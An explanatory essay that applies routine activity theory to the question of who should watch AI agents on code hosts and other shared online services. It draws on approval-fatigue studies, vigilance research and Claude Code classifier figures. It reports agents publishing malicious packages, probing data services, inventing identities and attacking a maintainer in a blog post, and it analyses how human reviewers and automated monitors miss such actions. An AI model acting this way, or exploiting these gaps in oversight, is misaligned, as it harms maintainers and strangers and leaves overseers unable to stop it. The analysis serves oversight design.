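# Who should oversee AI agents in shared digital spaces

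## Which agents need watching, and who could watch them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things, with little human direction. Most agents today combine a language model, which produces text, with software that turns some of that text into actions. Many of them work in shared digital spaces, which are online services, such as code hosts, marketplaces and forums, where people and agents with different owners interact. Someone has to watch what agents do there and stop them when they do harm, but it is not obvious who. It could be the company that trained the model, the business that runs the agent, the person it works for, the owner of the service, or the people affected by the agent's actions.

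Some agents do need watching. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) coded 18 incidents from 2026 in which agents departed from their instructions or limits. Agents published malicious software packages, probed public data services for weaknesses and invented identities to win over a volunteer who maintained open-source software. Most of the incidents happened in training, testing or research rather than in ordinary use. The collection cannot show how common such conduct is, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed.

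No sharp line separates agents from other software. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. In its account, a system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, operate in more complex environments, cope better with the unexpected, and do more without human help. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, borrows an older computer science definition that also requires social ability, which matters a good deal in a space full of other people's agents.

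What an agent can change, and for whom, is a better guide to which agents need watching than either definition. An agent that reads a forum and writes a summary for its user can mislead only that user, who chose to rely on it. Once the agent can post, buy, or alter code, its mistakes can affect people who never chose to rely on it. The agents that need watchers besides their own users are therefore those that can act in a shared space without a human approving each step. Sending messages counts as acting because, as Shavit and colleagues note, an agent barred from some action could email a human and persuade them to do it.

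An overseer who waits for criminal behaviour will miss most of what is worth stopping early. Campedelli distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from technical or social expectations, from unlawful behaviour, which breaks a codified rule, and from criminal behaviour, which falls under criminal law.

### One agent, five parties

Suppose a five-person firm sells a small accounting program. Its code is on a public code host, a website where programmers store software, report bugs and propose changes to one another's work. One of the firm's engineers sets up an agent to answer bug reports and propose code changes, which a human can accept or reject. The agent runs on a language model that another company trained and serves over the internet. It works well for some weeks. Then, without anyone asking it to, the agent starts proposing changes to other people's projects that the firm's program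 depends on, and writing to the maintainers to urge them to accept.

In this example, the developer is the company that trained the model. The deployer is the firm, which runs the agent and sets its tools and permissions. The user is the engineer whose task the agent carries out. In a firm this small, the user and deployer are nearly the same, but in a product for the general public they would be strangers. The platform is the code host, which owns the shared space. The affected parties are the maintainers who receive the changes and, less directly, anyone who installs their software, none of whom has an agreement with the firm.

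Something similar seems to have happened in early 2026. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, closed a change proposed by an agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer. The person who ran the agent was anonymous and came forward only later, so Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence in the claim that the agent acted on its own.

Three of the five parties come from the OpenAI white paper by Shavit and colleagues, which names the developer, the deployer and the user as the primary ones. The paper mentions outsiders only in passing. It suggests that an airline could require a human's consent before selling a ticket, and that tool providers could require an agent's identity before a risky transaction. It leaves open when an outsider may shut down somebody else's agent, and it gives platforms no role of their own. This simplification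 is reasonable for a paper about the life-cycle of a single agent, where the harm often falls on the user. In a shared space the harm falls on others, and the two parties missing from the paper's list are often the ones who see it.

When more parties are responsible, each can blame the others, as an example from the same paper shows. A user asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have checked whether the buyer was human. Blame is assigned after the harm, whereas a duty to prevent harm requires someone to watch for it and stop it. To assign that duty sensibly, it helps to know which of these parties would have been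 there, seen the trouble and stepped in.

### Handlers, guardians and place managers

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, in which a crime occurs when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. The theory shifts attention from the offender's character to where other people are. For example, a retired person who is home during the day may prevent a burglary next door without knowing it.

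The original version had one kind of watcher. By 1995 there were three, which Felson described in *Those Who Discourage Crime*, crediting the criminologist John Eck. A handler supervises the potential offender, as a parent supervises a teenager. A guardian protects the potential target, as a student watches a bag in the library. A place manager, such as a doorman or a bus driver, looks after the setting. An offender has to get away from the handler and find an unguarded target in a place where no manager interferes, so an effective watcher in any of these roles can stop the attempt.

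Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the scheme to agents with little change. The handler is whoever can constrain the agent itself, through its instructions, its permissions or a monitor on its activity. The guardian protects the system or person that the agent could harm. The place manager runs the setting and decides who may enter and what they may do there. In the example, the developer, the firm and the engineer are handlers, the maintainers are guardians of their own projects, and the code host is a place manager. A party can have more than one role. A maintainer who can bar an account from her project is also the manager of that smaller place within the code host, and a code host that scans incoming code for malware is also a guardian. "Watcher" covers all three roles, whether a human or an automated system fills them.

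A theory of crime can apply to software, even though software has no guilty mind. Cohen and Felson took the supply of likely offenders as given and asked what happens when one of them meets a target. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Felson preferred the word "likely" to "motivated" for exactly this reason. To apply the theory to an agent, we need only assume that the agent will sometimes do what it should not. The maintainers are in the same position whether the cause is a training process that rewarded the wrong thing, a vague instruction, or text that a stranger planted where the agent would read it.

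Philosophers dispute whether something without beliefs and desires can act at all. Campedelli sides with those who judge agency by observable interaction, autonomy and adaptability, but routine activity theory works on either view. It also avoids his strongest doubt about applying human criminology to machines, which concerns the theories of differential association and social learning. These theories explain crime by what people learn from those around them, and machine learning differs from human social learning in ways that could make the explanation fail.

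Felson's original handler was a parent, who influences a child through affection. Affection doesn't restrain an AI agent, so its handler relies on control over its instructions, permissions and access keys. The other half of a handler's job, which depends on somebody recognising whose child this is, carries over rather well. Felson observes that cars let teenagers misbehave where nobody knew them. An anonymous account on a code host keeps people from reaching an agent's deployer in much the same way.

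A less visible loss is deterrence. People often prevent crime merely by being around, and Felson thinks this inadvertent interference is the most common kind. It works because the offender sees the neighbour and decides against the crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid found nothing in their incidents that corresponds to classical deterrence, which depends on the offender expecting a penalty. An onlooker's presence therefore can't be relied on to restrain an agent, and the onlooker will probably have to intervene.

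### Meeting without a common time or place

Critics have most strongly challenged the theory's requirement that offender and target meet in time and space. Yar (2005) asked whether that requirement can apply to crime on computer networks. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) summarises his concern that virtual spaces are volatile, unlike streets, that no distance separates them, and that online activity lacks the daily order of commuting and closing hours. Without distance or regular timing, it is hard to say that a target was close to an offender or that its guardian was away. Yar thought that the theory's core concepts could be adapted, but that these differences prevented it from being applied wholesale.

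The usual reply, made by Reyns, Henson and Fisher (2011) in *Being Pursued Online*, is that a network can bring people together even when they are not there at the same time. For example, a victim may open a fraudulent email long after it was sent. Miró-Llinares and Moneva call the settings of such encounters cyber places, and point out that they differ from one another as streets do. Contact may be live or stored, entry open or restricted, and traffic heavy or light. People may come to work, shop or pass the time. Platforms decide most of these features, so it makes sense to speak of place managers online.

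For agents, the reply means that an online guardian counts as present if they can look before the harm is done. How long they have depends on the design of the space. A code change that an agent proposes sits on a page until somebody accepts or refuses it, so a guardian can be asleep when the agent acts and still review the change before it goes in. A message takes effect as soon as someone reads it, and an agent with permission to publish directly leaves no time to check.

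The evidence for the adapted theory is mixed. In a survey of 974 college students, Reyns and colleagues found that online guardianship, exposure, proximity to offenders, attractiveness as a target and the students' own online deviance predicted who became a victim of cyberstalking. In *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016) wrote that neither theoretical analysis nor earlier studies had settled whether the theory fits. They ran a new test on 9,161 people, which Lemieux and Abouzeid read as a partial vindication. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory’s Applicability in Cybercrimes* (2022) still reported inconsistent findings. These studies all concern human victims. For agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incidents fit the pattern the theory describes, and they have no causal test to support it. The theory can therefore help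 identify who fills each role, but it can't predict how often an agent will get past its guardians.

### Four levels of responsibility

Two people in the same position may put in very different amounts of effort. Felson, adapting a classification by the criminologist Ronald Clarke, sorts watchers by the kind of responsibility they have. Owners, family and friends have personal responsibility. Employees whose job includes looking after the thing in question have assigned responsibility, and may lose that job if they fail. Other employees, such as an accountant who passes the jewellery counter on the way to lunch and notices somebody hovering, have diffuse responsibility. Bystanders and visitors have only general responsibility.

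He claims that action becomes less likely and less direct further down this order. Direct intervention means stopping the conduct oneself, and indirect intervention means alerting someone who can. Someone with personal responsibility will probably speak to the offender, while a bystander who does anything will probably look for someone more responsible or call the police afterwards. If it takes three conversations to find a person willing to confront the offender, the offender may be gone.

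Crossing the four levels with the three roles gives twelve kinds of watcher. For agents in shared digital spaces they might look like this:

| Responsibility | Handler (the agent) | Guardian (the target) | Place manager (the space) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The engineer who set the agent up for her own work | A maintainer checking changes to a project she founded | The owner of a small forum who reads every new post |
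| Assigned | An employee of the developer who reviews misuse alerts | A security specialist whom a project pays to inspect incoming code | A member of the code host's abuse team |
| Diffuse | A salesperson at the firm who sees an odd message from the agent | A paid writer of the project's manual who spots a strange edit | A billing clerk at the code host who comes across a suspicious account |
| General | A stranger who writes to the firm about its agent | A passing programmer who comments that a change looks wrong | Another account holder who reports the agent to the code host |

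The same person can rank high in one column and low in another. The maintainer in the running example has personal responsibility for her project and can close an unwanted change in seconds. But she is a stranger to the agent, so she has at most general responsibility for it and can only tell someone about it. Her project is safe, but the agent moves on to the next one. The engineer could stop all the unwanted changes by withdrawing a permission, but they appear in projects she has no reason to visit.

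The developer also ranks lower in the table than one might expect. Whatever a company's obligations for its model, nobody there has a personal tie to one small firm's agent among all the others that run on it. Its staff reach the assigned level only if the company has given someone the job of oversight. Automated monitors have no level at all, because software has no job to lose. They are closer to the equipment that Felson recommends for the jewellery clerk, a mirror to watch the goods and a button to summon help, and they are of little use if nobody has the duty to respond to their alerts. For agents, such tools are part of "oversight infrastructure", the shared technical and institutional systems for identifying, recording, monitoring, reporting and stopping them.

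Felson says openly that he assumes general responsibility is the weakest kind, person for person. The claim was controversial when he wrote. Jane Jacobs and Oscar Newman, who wrote about cities and their design, had put their faith in the natural surveillance of people going about their business. Pat Mayhew, a crime prevention researcher, and Clarke thought employees with an assignment counted for more. Mayhew had found that too many people nearby could make matters worse through diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each witness to do less when others could also act. But a colleague told Felson that bystanders in Israel readily take responsibility for preventing crime. Felson asked in reply whether a crowd of Israelis who do not know you would look after your briefcase better than you would. That is a good question, but it doesn't provide evidence for his ordering. Research on guardians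 did little to settle the matter either. *Guardianship for crime prevention* (Hollis-Peel, Reynald and colleagues, 2011) reviewed that research and found support for the idea of guardianship but no high-quality field tests.

The qualification "person for person" matters on a public code host, where thousands of strangers may see a page that one employee is supposed to check. Many weak watchers could in principle outperform a single strong one, depending on how much diffusion of responsibility makes each of them less likely to act.

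### From presence to action

A watcher named in the table may still be ineffective. Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish a controller who exists from one who can intervene effectively, and oversight can fail at any of four steps between the two. The watcher has to be present, meaning able to see the conduct in time, and she has to be watching, recognise what she sees as trouble, and act on it directly or indirectly. A watcher who does all four is capable in the theory's sense. The criminologist Danielle Reynald's interviews with residents about their own guardianship suggest similar steps.

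The example shows how each link can fail on its own. The engineer has access to the agent's full log but has stopped opening it. At one project, a maintainer reads the agent's message closely and mistakes it for the work of an eager newcomer. At another, the maintainer sees at once that something is wrong and closes the change, but tells nobody. A third project has had no active maintainer for two years. Willingness to act also depends on outside pressure from regulators, courts and insurers. Criminologists call these super controllers because they give watchers reasons to do their job.

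Since each link depends on the one before, the chances multiply:

P(acts) = P(present) × P(watches, if present) × P(notices, if watching) × P(acts, if she notices)

In an invented example, a maintainer is in a position to see nine in ten of an agent's harmful changes before they do harm. She looks properly at half of those, recognises the trouble in half of what she looks at, and acts on eight in ten of the cases she recognises. She therefore stops fewer than one in five (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18), even though she succeeds at least half the time at each step. Making her always present would raise the result only to 0.20, while making her recognise all the trouble she looks at would raise it to 0.36.

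Adding watchers helps, but less than it would if they acted independently. If three maintainers each had an independent 0.18 chance of acting on the same change, at least one would act about 45 per cent of the time. Their chances are unlikely to be independent, because each may hold back knowing the other two could act, and all three may be persuaded by the same well-written explanation. Automated monitors can also fail along with the agents they watch. Shavit and colleagues warn that malicious text that hijacks an agent can also hijack the monitor that reads it, leaving both hijackings unreported.

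## Estimating whether a watcher will notice

Noticing includes the two middle links of the chain, watching and recognising trouble, and the hypothetical maintainer had a one-in-two chance at each. Nobody seems to have measured these chances for maintainers who face strangers' agents, so we have to estimate them using similar measurements from residential streets, camera control rooms, laboratory search tasks and software in which people approve an agent's actions one at a time. The approval software is the closest comparison.

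### Who looks

*Guardians on Guardianship* (Reynald, 2010) reports interviews with 255 residents of 13 Dutch neighbourhoods in and near The Hague. The interviewers rang doorbells during the day, so the residents were at or near home and could have been watching the street. When asked whether they had ever seen anything suspicious there, 38 (15%) said they did not pay attention. Some had no time, some thought it was not their responsibility, and some did not want to get involved. About two-thirds of these 38 lived in high-crime neighbourhoods, where there was presumably more to see.

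The other residents had noticed something suspicious at least once, but a person can do that while hardly ever looking out of the window, so this does not put the watching link at 85%. *Who is watching* (Reynald and Moir, 2019) comes closer to measuring how often residents watch. Based on the daily routines that 4,824 Dutch respondents described, it tentatively estimates that residents watch for roughly a quarter of the time they are at home. People who felt responsible for guarding the place watched more, as did people with security training, while more trusting people watched less.

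Trust probably works the same way with agents. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing work over to it once it had proved good. This is sensible as long as errors stay as rare as they were during the checking. If an update or a new kind of task makes errors more common, the user will no longer be checking for them.

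For somebody with no duty to look, 25% is a better starting guess than 85%. Even 25% may well be too high for an agent's log, because the engineer in the running example has to open a file, whereas a street is visible from the kitchen. A count of how often she opened the file last month would be a better guide than any figure from the Netherlands.

Many security cameras record with nobody at the screen, so a camera can cover an area without anyone looking at it. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from 40 years of research, each comparing crime before and after in an area with cameras and an area without. In active schemes people watch the live pictures, and in passive ones the cameras only store them for later. The results are given as a ratio, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means that crime fell more where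 the cameras were. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) gives the ratio as 1.17 for active schemes (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.27) and 1.02 for passive schemes (0.95 to 1.08). The passive result is indistinguishable from no effect. *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, the College of Policing's guide for British police, translates the active figure into 15% less crime.

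Part of the apparent benefit of live watching may come from other things about Britain, because British schemes did better than those elsewhere and none of the British evaluations involved cameras that the reviewers could identify as passive. The College of Policing calls the quality of the evidence very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low rating on a standard appraisal tool, partly because Piza and his co-authors had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual evaluations.

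Cameras may also work by making offenders afraid of getting caught, and nobody can rely on an agent to feel that fear. A log that nobody reads should therefore do no more to prevent harm by an agent than a passive camera does to prevent theft, although it may be very useful afterwards. Who watches the screen also seems to matter. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which collects such research for police forces, reports that a follow-up review in 2020 found the biggest reductions where security personnel operated the cameras. This fits Felson's view that people assigned to a job do more than people who happen to be around.

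### Knowing what is normal

The residents in The Hague who did watch most often said they became suspicious because of antisocial behaviour such as shouting or drug use (47%), followed by secretive behaviour (37%), aimless hanging around (18%), nervousness under observation (12%) and looking into cars or windows (11%). But many described these cues as departures from what was usual on their own street, and one said that a person must have lived there for some years to know what to look for. Reynald concludes that recognising suspicious behaviour depends on knowing what is normal in a place, and that people learn this by watching. Talking with neighbours also helps, and several residents credited jobs in the police or private security. People who seldom watch are therefore also less able to interpret what they do see.

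However, the interviews measured residents' suspicion, and nobody checked whether the people they suspected had done anything wrong. Some residents said that immigrants or people in untidy clothes stood out. A sense of what is normal can become a prejudice against newcomers, and a maintainer who treats every unfamiliar account as a threat will turn away human beginners along with the agents.

Most of the Dutch cues don't help in watching an agent, which has no facial expressions and no reason to loiter. Familiarity with the setting still helps, but in the running example the parties are familiar with different things. The maintainer knows whether her project needs the proposed change. The engineer knows that she never asked for it. Staff at the code host know neither, but unlike any single maintainer, they can see one account making similar proposals to forty projects in an afternoon. An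 estimate of whether a watcher will recognize trouble therefore has to specify the kind of trouble, because the same watcher may be very good at recognizing one kind and very bad at recognizing another.

Some problems look normal to everyone watching. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the defects that passed and remained highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence in front of them and misread it. They were busy throughout, so anyone judging by their clicks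 and scrolling would have thought they were supervising diligently.

The watcher may also be looking at the wrong thing. In 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the software had asked for permission but showed only the command, not what it would do to the files. An instruction to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, which the user can't learn from the prompt however carefully they read it.

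### Long shifts and rare events

People also detect less as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948. His participants watched or listened for occasional brief signals, and after the first half hour they reliably missed more of them. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that simply telling reviewers to stay alert may not help. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decrement among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still dispute its cause.

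People also miss more targets when targets are rare. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Among professionals, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

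A person may miss a target in plain view because she cannot tell it from the harmless items, or because she can tell but wants more evidence before she calls anything a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications to find out which of these changes when targets are rare. Observers' ability to tell targets apart did not change detectably, but the amount of evidence they required rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Professional observers showed no reliable advantage over novices. This suggests that teaching reviewers what a harmful action looks like will not be enough, because they also need to expect one.

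Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they had been right made the shift larger. They attribute this to the rarity of targets: nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only one improved detection. It placed short bursts, in which targets were common and people got feedback, among long stretches without feedback. The bursts also produced more false alarms. The equivalent for agents would be to occasionally plant test cases among the real ones and tell reviewers how they did on them.

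These experiments used pictures, and the results may be different for reading commands or code. Small studies in the pool tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weaker results went unpublished. In most of the experiments, the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images. Errors by agents are probably rarer than that, since an agent that went wrong in 2% of its actions would probably not stay in use for long. The shift grew with the difference in frequency, so it could be larger for people watching agents.

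### People approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a new default for most subscribers, in which a classifier reviews these actions instead. The classifier is a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous. The announcement compares the two arrangements in more detail than any other published source.

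Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That rate alone does not show carelessness, because a careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the actions were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows that they sometimes push back. But users can reject a plan over taste or approach as well as safety, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

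Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each tester's session with the agent in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

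The invented maintainer in the chain stopped 20% of the harmful changes she was in a position to see (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8), compared with the testers' 13.6%. The testers' figure also combines looking, recognising and acting, but acting took them only a click, so nearly all their failures must have been in looking or recognising.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in total. Testers would have caught about 16 of these if they had done as well on them as on the rest, but they caught 6, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too. Having testers review what the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands caught from 89% to just under 90%.

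Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One would expect this drop from approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading that develops when a person has to answer too many prompts. The announcement does not state whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so fast clickers, who reach the fiftieth prompt soonest, may account for some of the drop. Still, the industry widely accepts that approval fatigue is a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named it as a core vulnerability in submissions to the US government, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

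Anthropic's third comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, these percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use.

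Anthropic had an interest in all these results, because it was announcing a change to its own product, and the same announcement promotes longer unattended runs and higher output. The experiment was also an easier test for the classifier than real use is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Both articles recommend that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

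An independent experiment produced a much higher figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to allow each action, one at a time, blocked about 60% of those seven.

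Several differences between the settings should have made the task easier for Yan's participants. More than a third of the actions they saw were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one such prompt in a whole session. Yan's participants also made 18 decisions rather than dozens, and their prompts described consequences in plain language. Not every approval was an oversight. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed, while only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. No single difference explains the gap between 14% and 60%, but the two figures give a usable range. A reviewer who sees many technical prompts and almost no dangerous ones should fall near the bottom of that range.

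In the experiment, participants who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the excesses, although cutting prompts is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue. A model handled the safer actions for one group, and another group wrote standing rules in advance. Both groups saw 10 or 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who decided everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Yan also found that participants in all three groups felt well in control, just as the programmers with the silent defects had felt confident. A supervisor's own sense of how well she is doing should therefore carry very little weight in the estimate.

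### Interruptions and automatic approval

People can supervise agents without approving each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some set limits in advance, some follow the work as it happens, and some review the result. Anthropic's usage data show people moving between these methods. In February 2026 the company published an analysis of millions of interactions with Claude Code and its other services. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the main figures. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with experience of about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) to about 9%.

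People can supervise less and interrupt more at the same time, because a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens and has little reason to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting becomes her main way of stopping it. Anthropic interprets the figures as this kind of change in strategy. Part of the rise in automatic approval may have another cause. Manual approval was the default setting, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so some users were probably just adjusting the product to their taste as they got to know it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

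Neither rate measures how many errors users caught. Suppose two users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 5 of those 100. One user stops all five mistakes and interrupts four more times out of impatience. The other interrupts nine times because the agent is slow, and misses every mistake. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Others happened because users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Calculating a catch rate would require the total number of errors, which the usage data do not include.

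The figures are more useful for estimating whether anyone is watching. Anthropic found that 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, but only 67% did on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off. An estimate of who is watching should therefore start from how people have configured the tool, because fewer and fewer of them keep the default settings.

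### False alarms

A company that runs many agents will have an automated monitor pick out suspicious actions and pass them to a human reviewer, instead of asking people to look at everything. Whether the reviewer notices the real trouble depends heavily on how much else the monitor sends her.

Take a platform on which agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which sounds respectable. The reviewer receives 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. In general,

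share of alerts that are real = (harmful actions × catch rate) ÷ (harmful actions × catch rate + harmless actions × false-alarm rate)

and here that is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. At two minutes per alert, the day's pile takes some 34 hours to review.

One person working an eight-hour day reviews 240 of the 1,009 alerts. If the alerts come in no particular order, she will see about two of the nine real ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets at a similar level of rarity. If she misses the same share, she will notice one or two of the day's ten harmful actions, even though the monitor catches 90% of them.

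If the false-alarm rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the monitor still catches nine harmful actions but raises only 109 alerts in total, which she can review in under four hours. About one alert in twelve is real. Even if she still misses 30% of the real ones, she notices about six harmful actions instead of one or two. Raising the monitor's catch rate to 100% without reducing false alarms would have made almost no difference, because it would have added only one real alert to a pile she could not finish.

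In practice, lowering the false-alarm rate usually means missing more excesses. The classifier in Claude Code has two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by its employees and measured a false-alarm rate of 8.5% for the filter alone and 0.4% for both stages. In a set of 52 real excesses, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. The table applies these rates to the same invented platform.

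| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 9 | 1,009 | 0.9% | 34 |
| Same, with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.1% | 9 | 109 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Anthropic's filter alone | 8.5% | 9.3 | 8,508 | 0.1% | 284 |
| Anthropic's two stages | 0.4% | 8.3 | 408 | 2% | 14 |

Adding the second stage means missing one more harmful action a day, but it saves 270 hours of review. This saving is hypothetical for Claude Code, which mostly avoids human review by returning a blocked action to the agent, which then looks for another way. A code host that had to decide whether to suspend somebody else's agent would actually save this time. The share of actions that are harmful is the least certain input, and the results depend heavily on it. If only one action in 100,000 were harmful,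 the two-stage monitor would produce about 480 false alarms for every harmful action it caught.

### What to check

Before putting a number on a watcher's chance of noticing, it is worth asking:

- How often does she actually look? Count the logs she opened or the changes she read. For someone with no duty to look, a quarter of the time is a reasonable first guess.
- Does she know what is normal for this project, this agent or this task, and is that the kind of normality the agent would disturb?
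- Would the harm show? People readily catch failed checks and often miss defects that pass them.
- Does the screen show her what the action will do, or only the command?
- What share of the items she reviews are harmful? At 1% or below, expect her to miss a third or more even when she looks.
- How many has she already reviewed today, and when did she last take a break?
- Can she finish the pile? If she can't, multiply by the share that she reaches.
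- Has anyone tested her with planted cases? If so, use that result in place of all the guesses above.

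## Estimating whether someone who notices will act

The invented maintainer acted on eight in ten of the harmful changes she recognised. Dutch residents gave nearly the same figure when interviewers asked about their own behaviour, but people tend to overstate how well they would act in a crisis, and other evidence points to a lower number. The figure also depends on what counts as acting. The maintainer can close an unwanted change in seconds, but warning the other projects the agent has visited, or finding out who runs it, could take her an afternoon.

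### What residents say they would do

Reynald's interviewers asked residents in and near The Hague whether they had ever seen anything suspicious, what they would ordinarily do about it, and whether they would step in themselves. Of the 217 residents who paid attention to their street, 80% said they would act: 41% would alert the police or some other authority, 16% would step in themselves, and 23% would do either, depending on how serious the trouble was. Another 11% would only keep watching, and 9% would ignore it.

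The residents who would either step in or call the police mostly dealt with small matters themselves and left large ones to the police. One would confront somebody stealing cheap goods but would phone the police about a burglar climbing into a house. If maintainers behave the same way, they will turn away a nuisance themselves and pass anything frightening to the code host. The host would then hear mainly about the worst cases, and their outcome would depend on how fast its staff respond.

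Since 85% of the residents watched and 80% of those would act, about 68% of the people at home would do both (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). The figure is about 79% in the low-crime neighbourhoods and 57% in the high-crime ones. All 19 people who would ignore trouble lived in high-crime neighbourhoods. One resident of a high-crime area had stopped calling the police because the local officer came hours later. We cannot tell from the interviews whether crime makes people less willing to act or their unwillingness leads to crime, but either way the high-crime areas, where residents most need guardians, have the fewest willing ones.

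The 68% is a share of people. We can't read it as the share of burglaries that residents would stop, because the 85% includes people who seldom look outside. If we replace the 85% with the estimate that residents watch for about a quarter of their time at home, the chance that a given resident sees a given incident and acts falls to about 20% (0.25 × 0.80), even if everyone who looks recognises the trouble.

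Even as a share of people, 68% is probably an upper limit. The interviewers recorded what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. People willing to talk to a stranger at the door for half an hour may also be more public-spirited than their neighbours. Survey results were less encouraging. Reynald's *Extending Guardianship through Surveillance Technology?* (2017), a set of seminar slides, reports that Dutch residents who witness crime or disorder most often watch covertly or ignore it, while Australians most often call the police. *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers who observe streets directly see fewer people monitoring and intervening than the interviews suggest.

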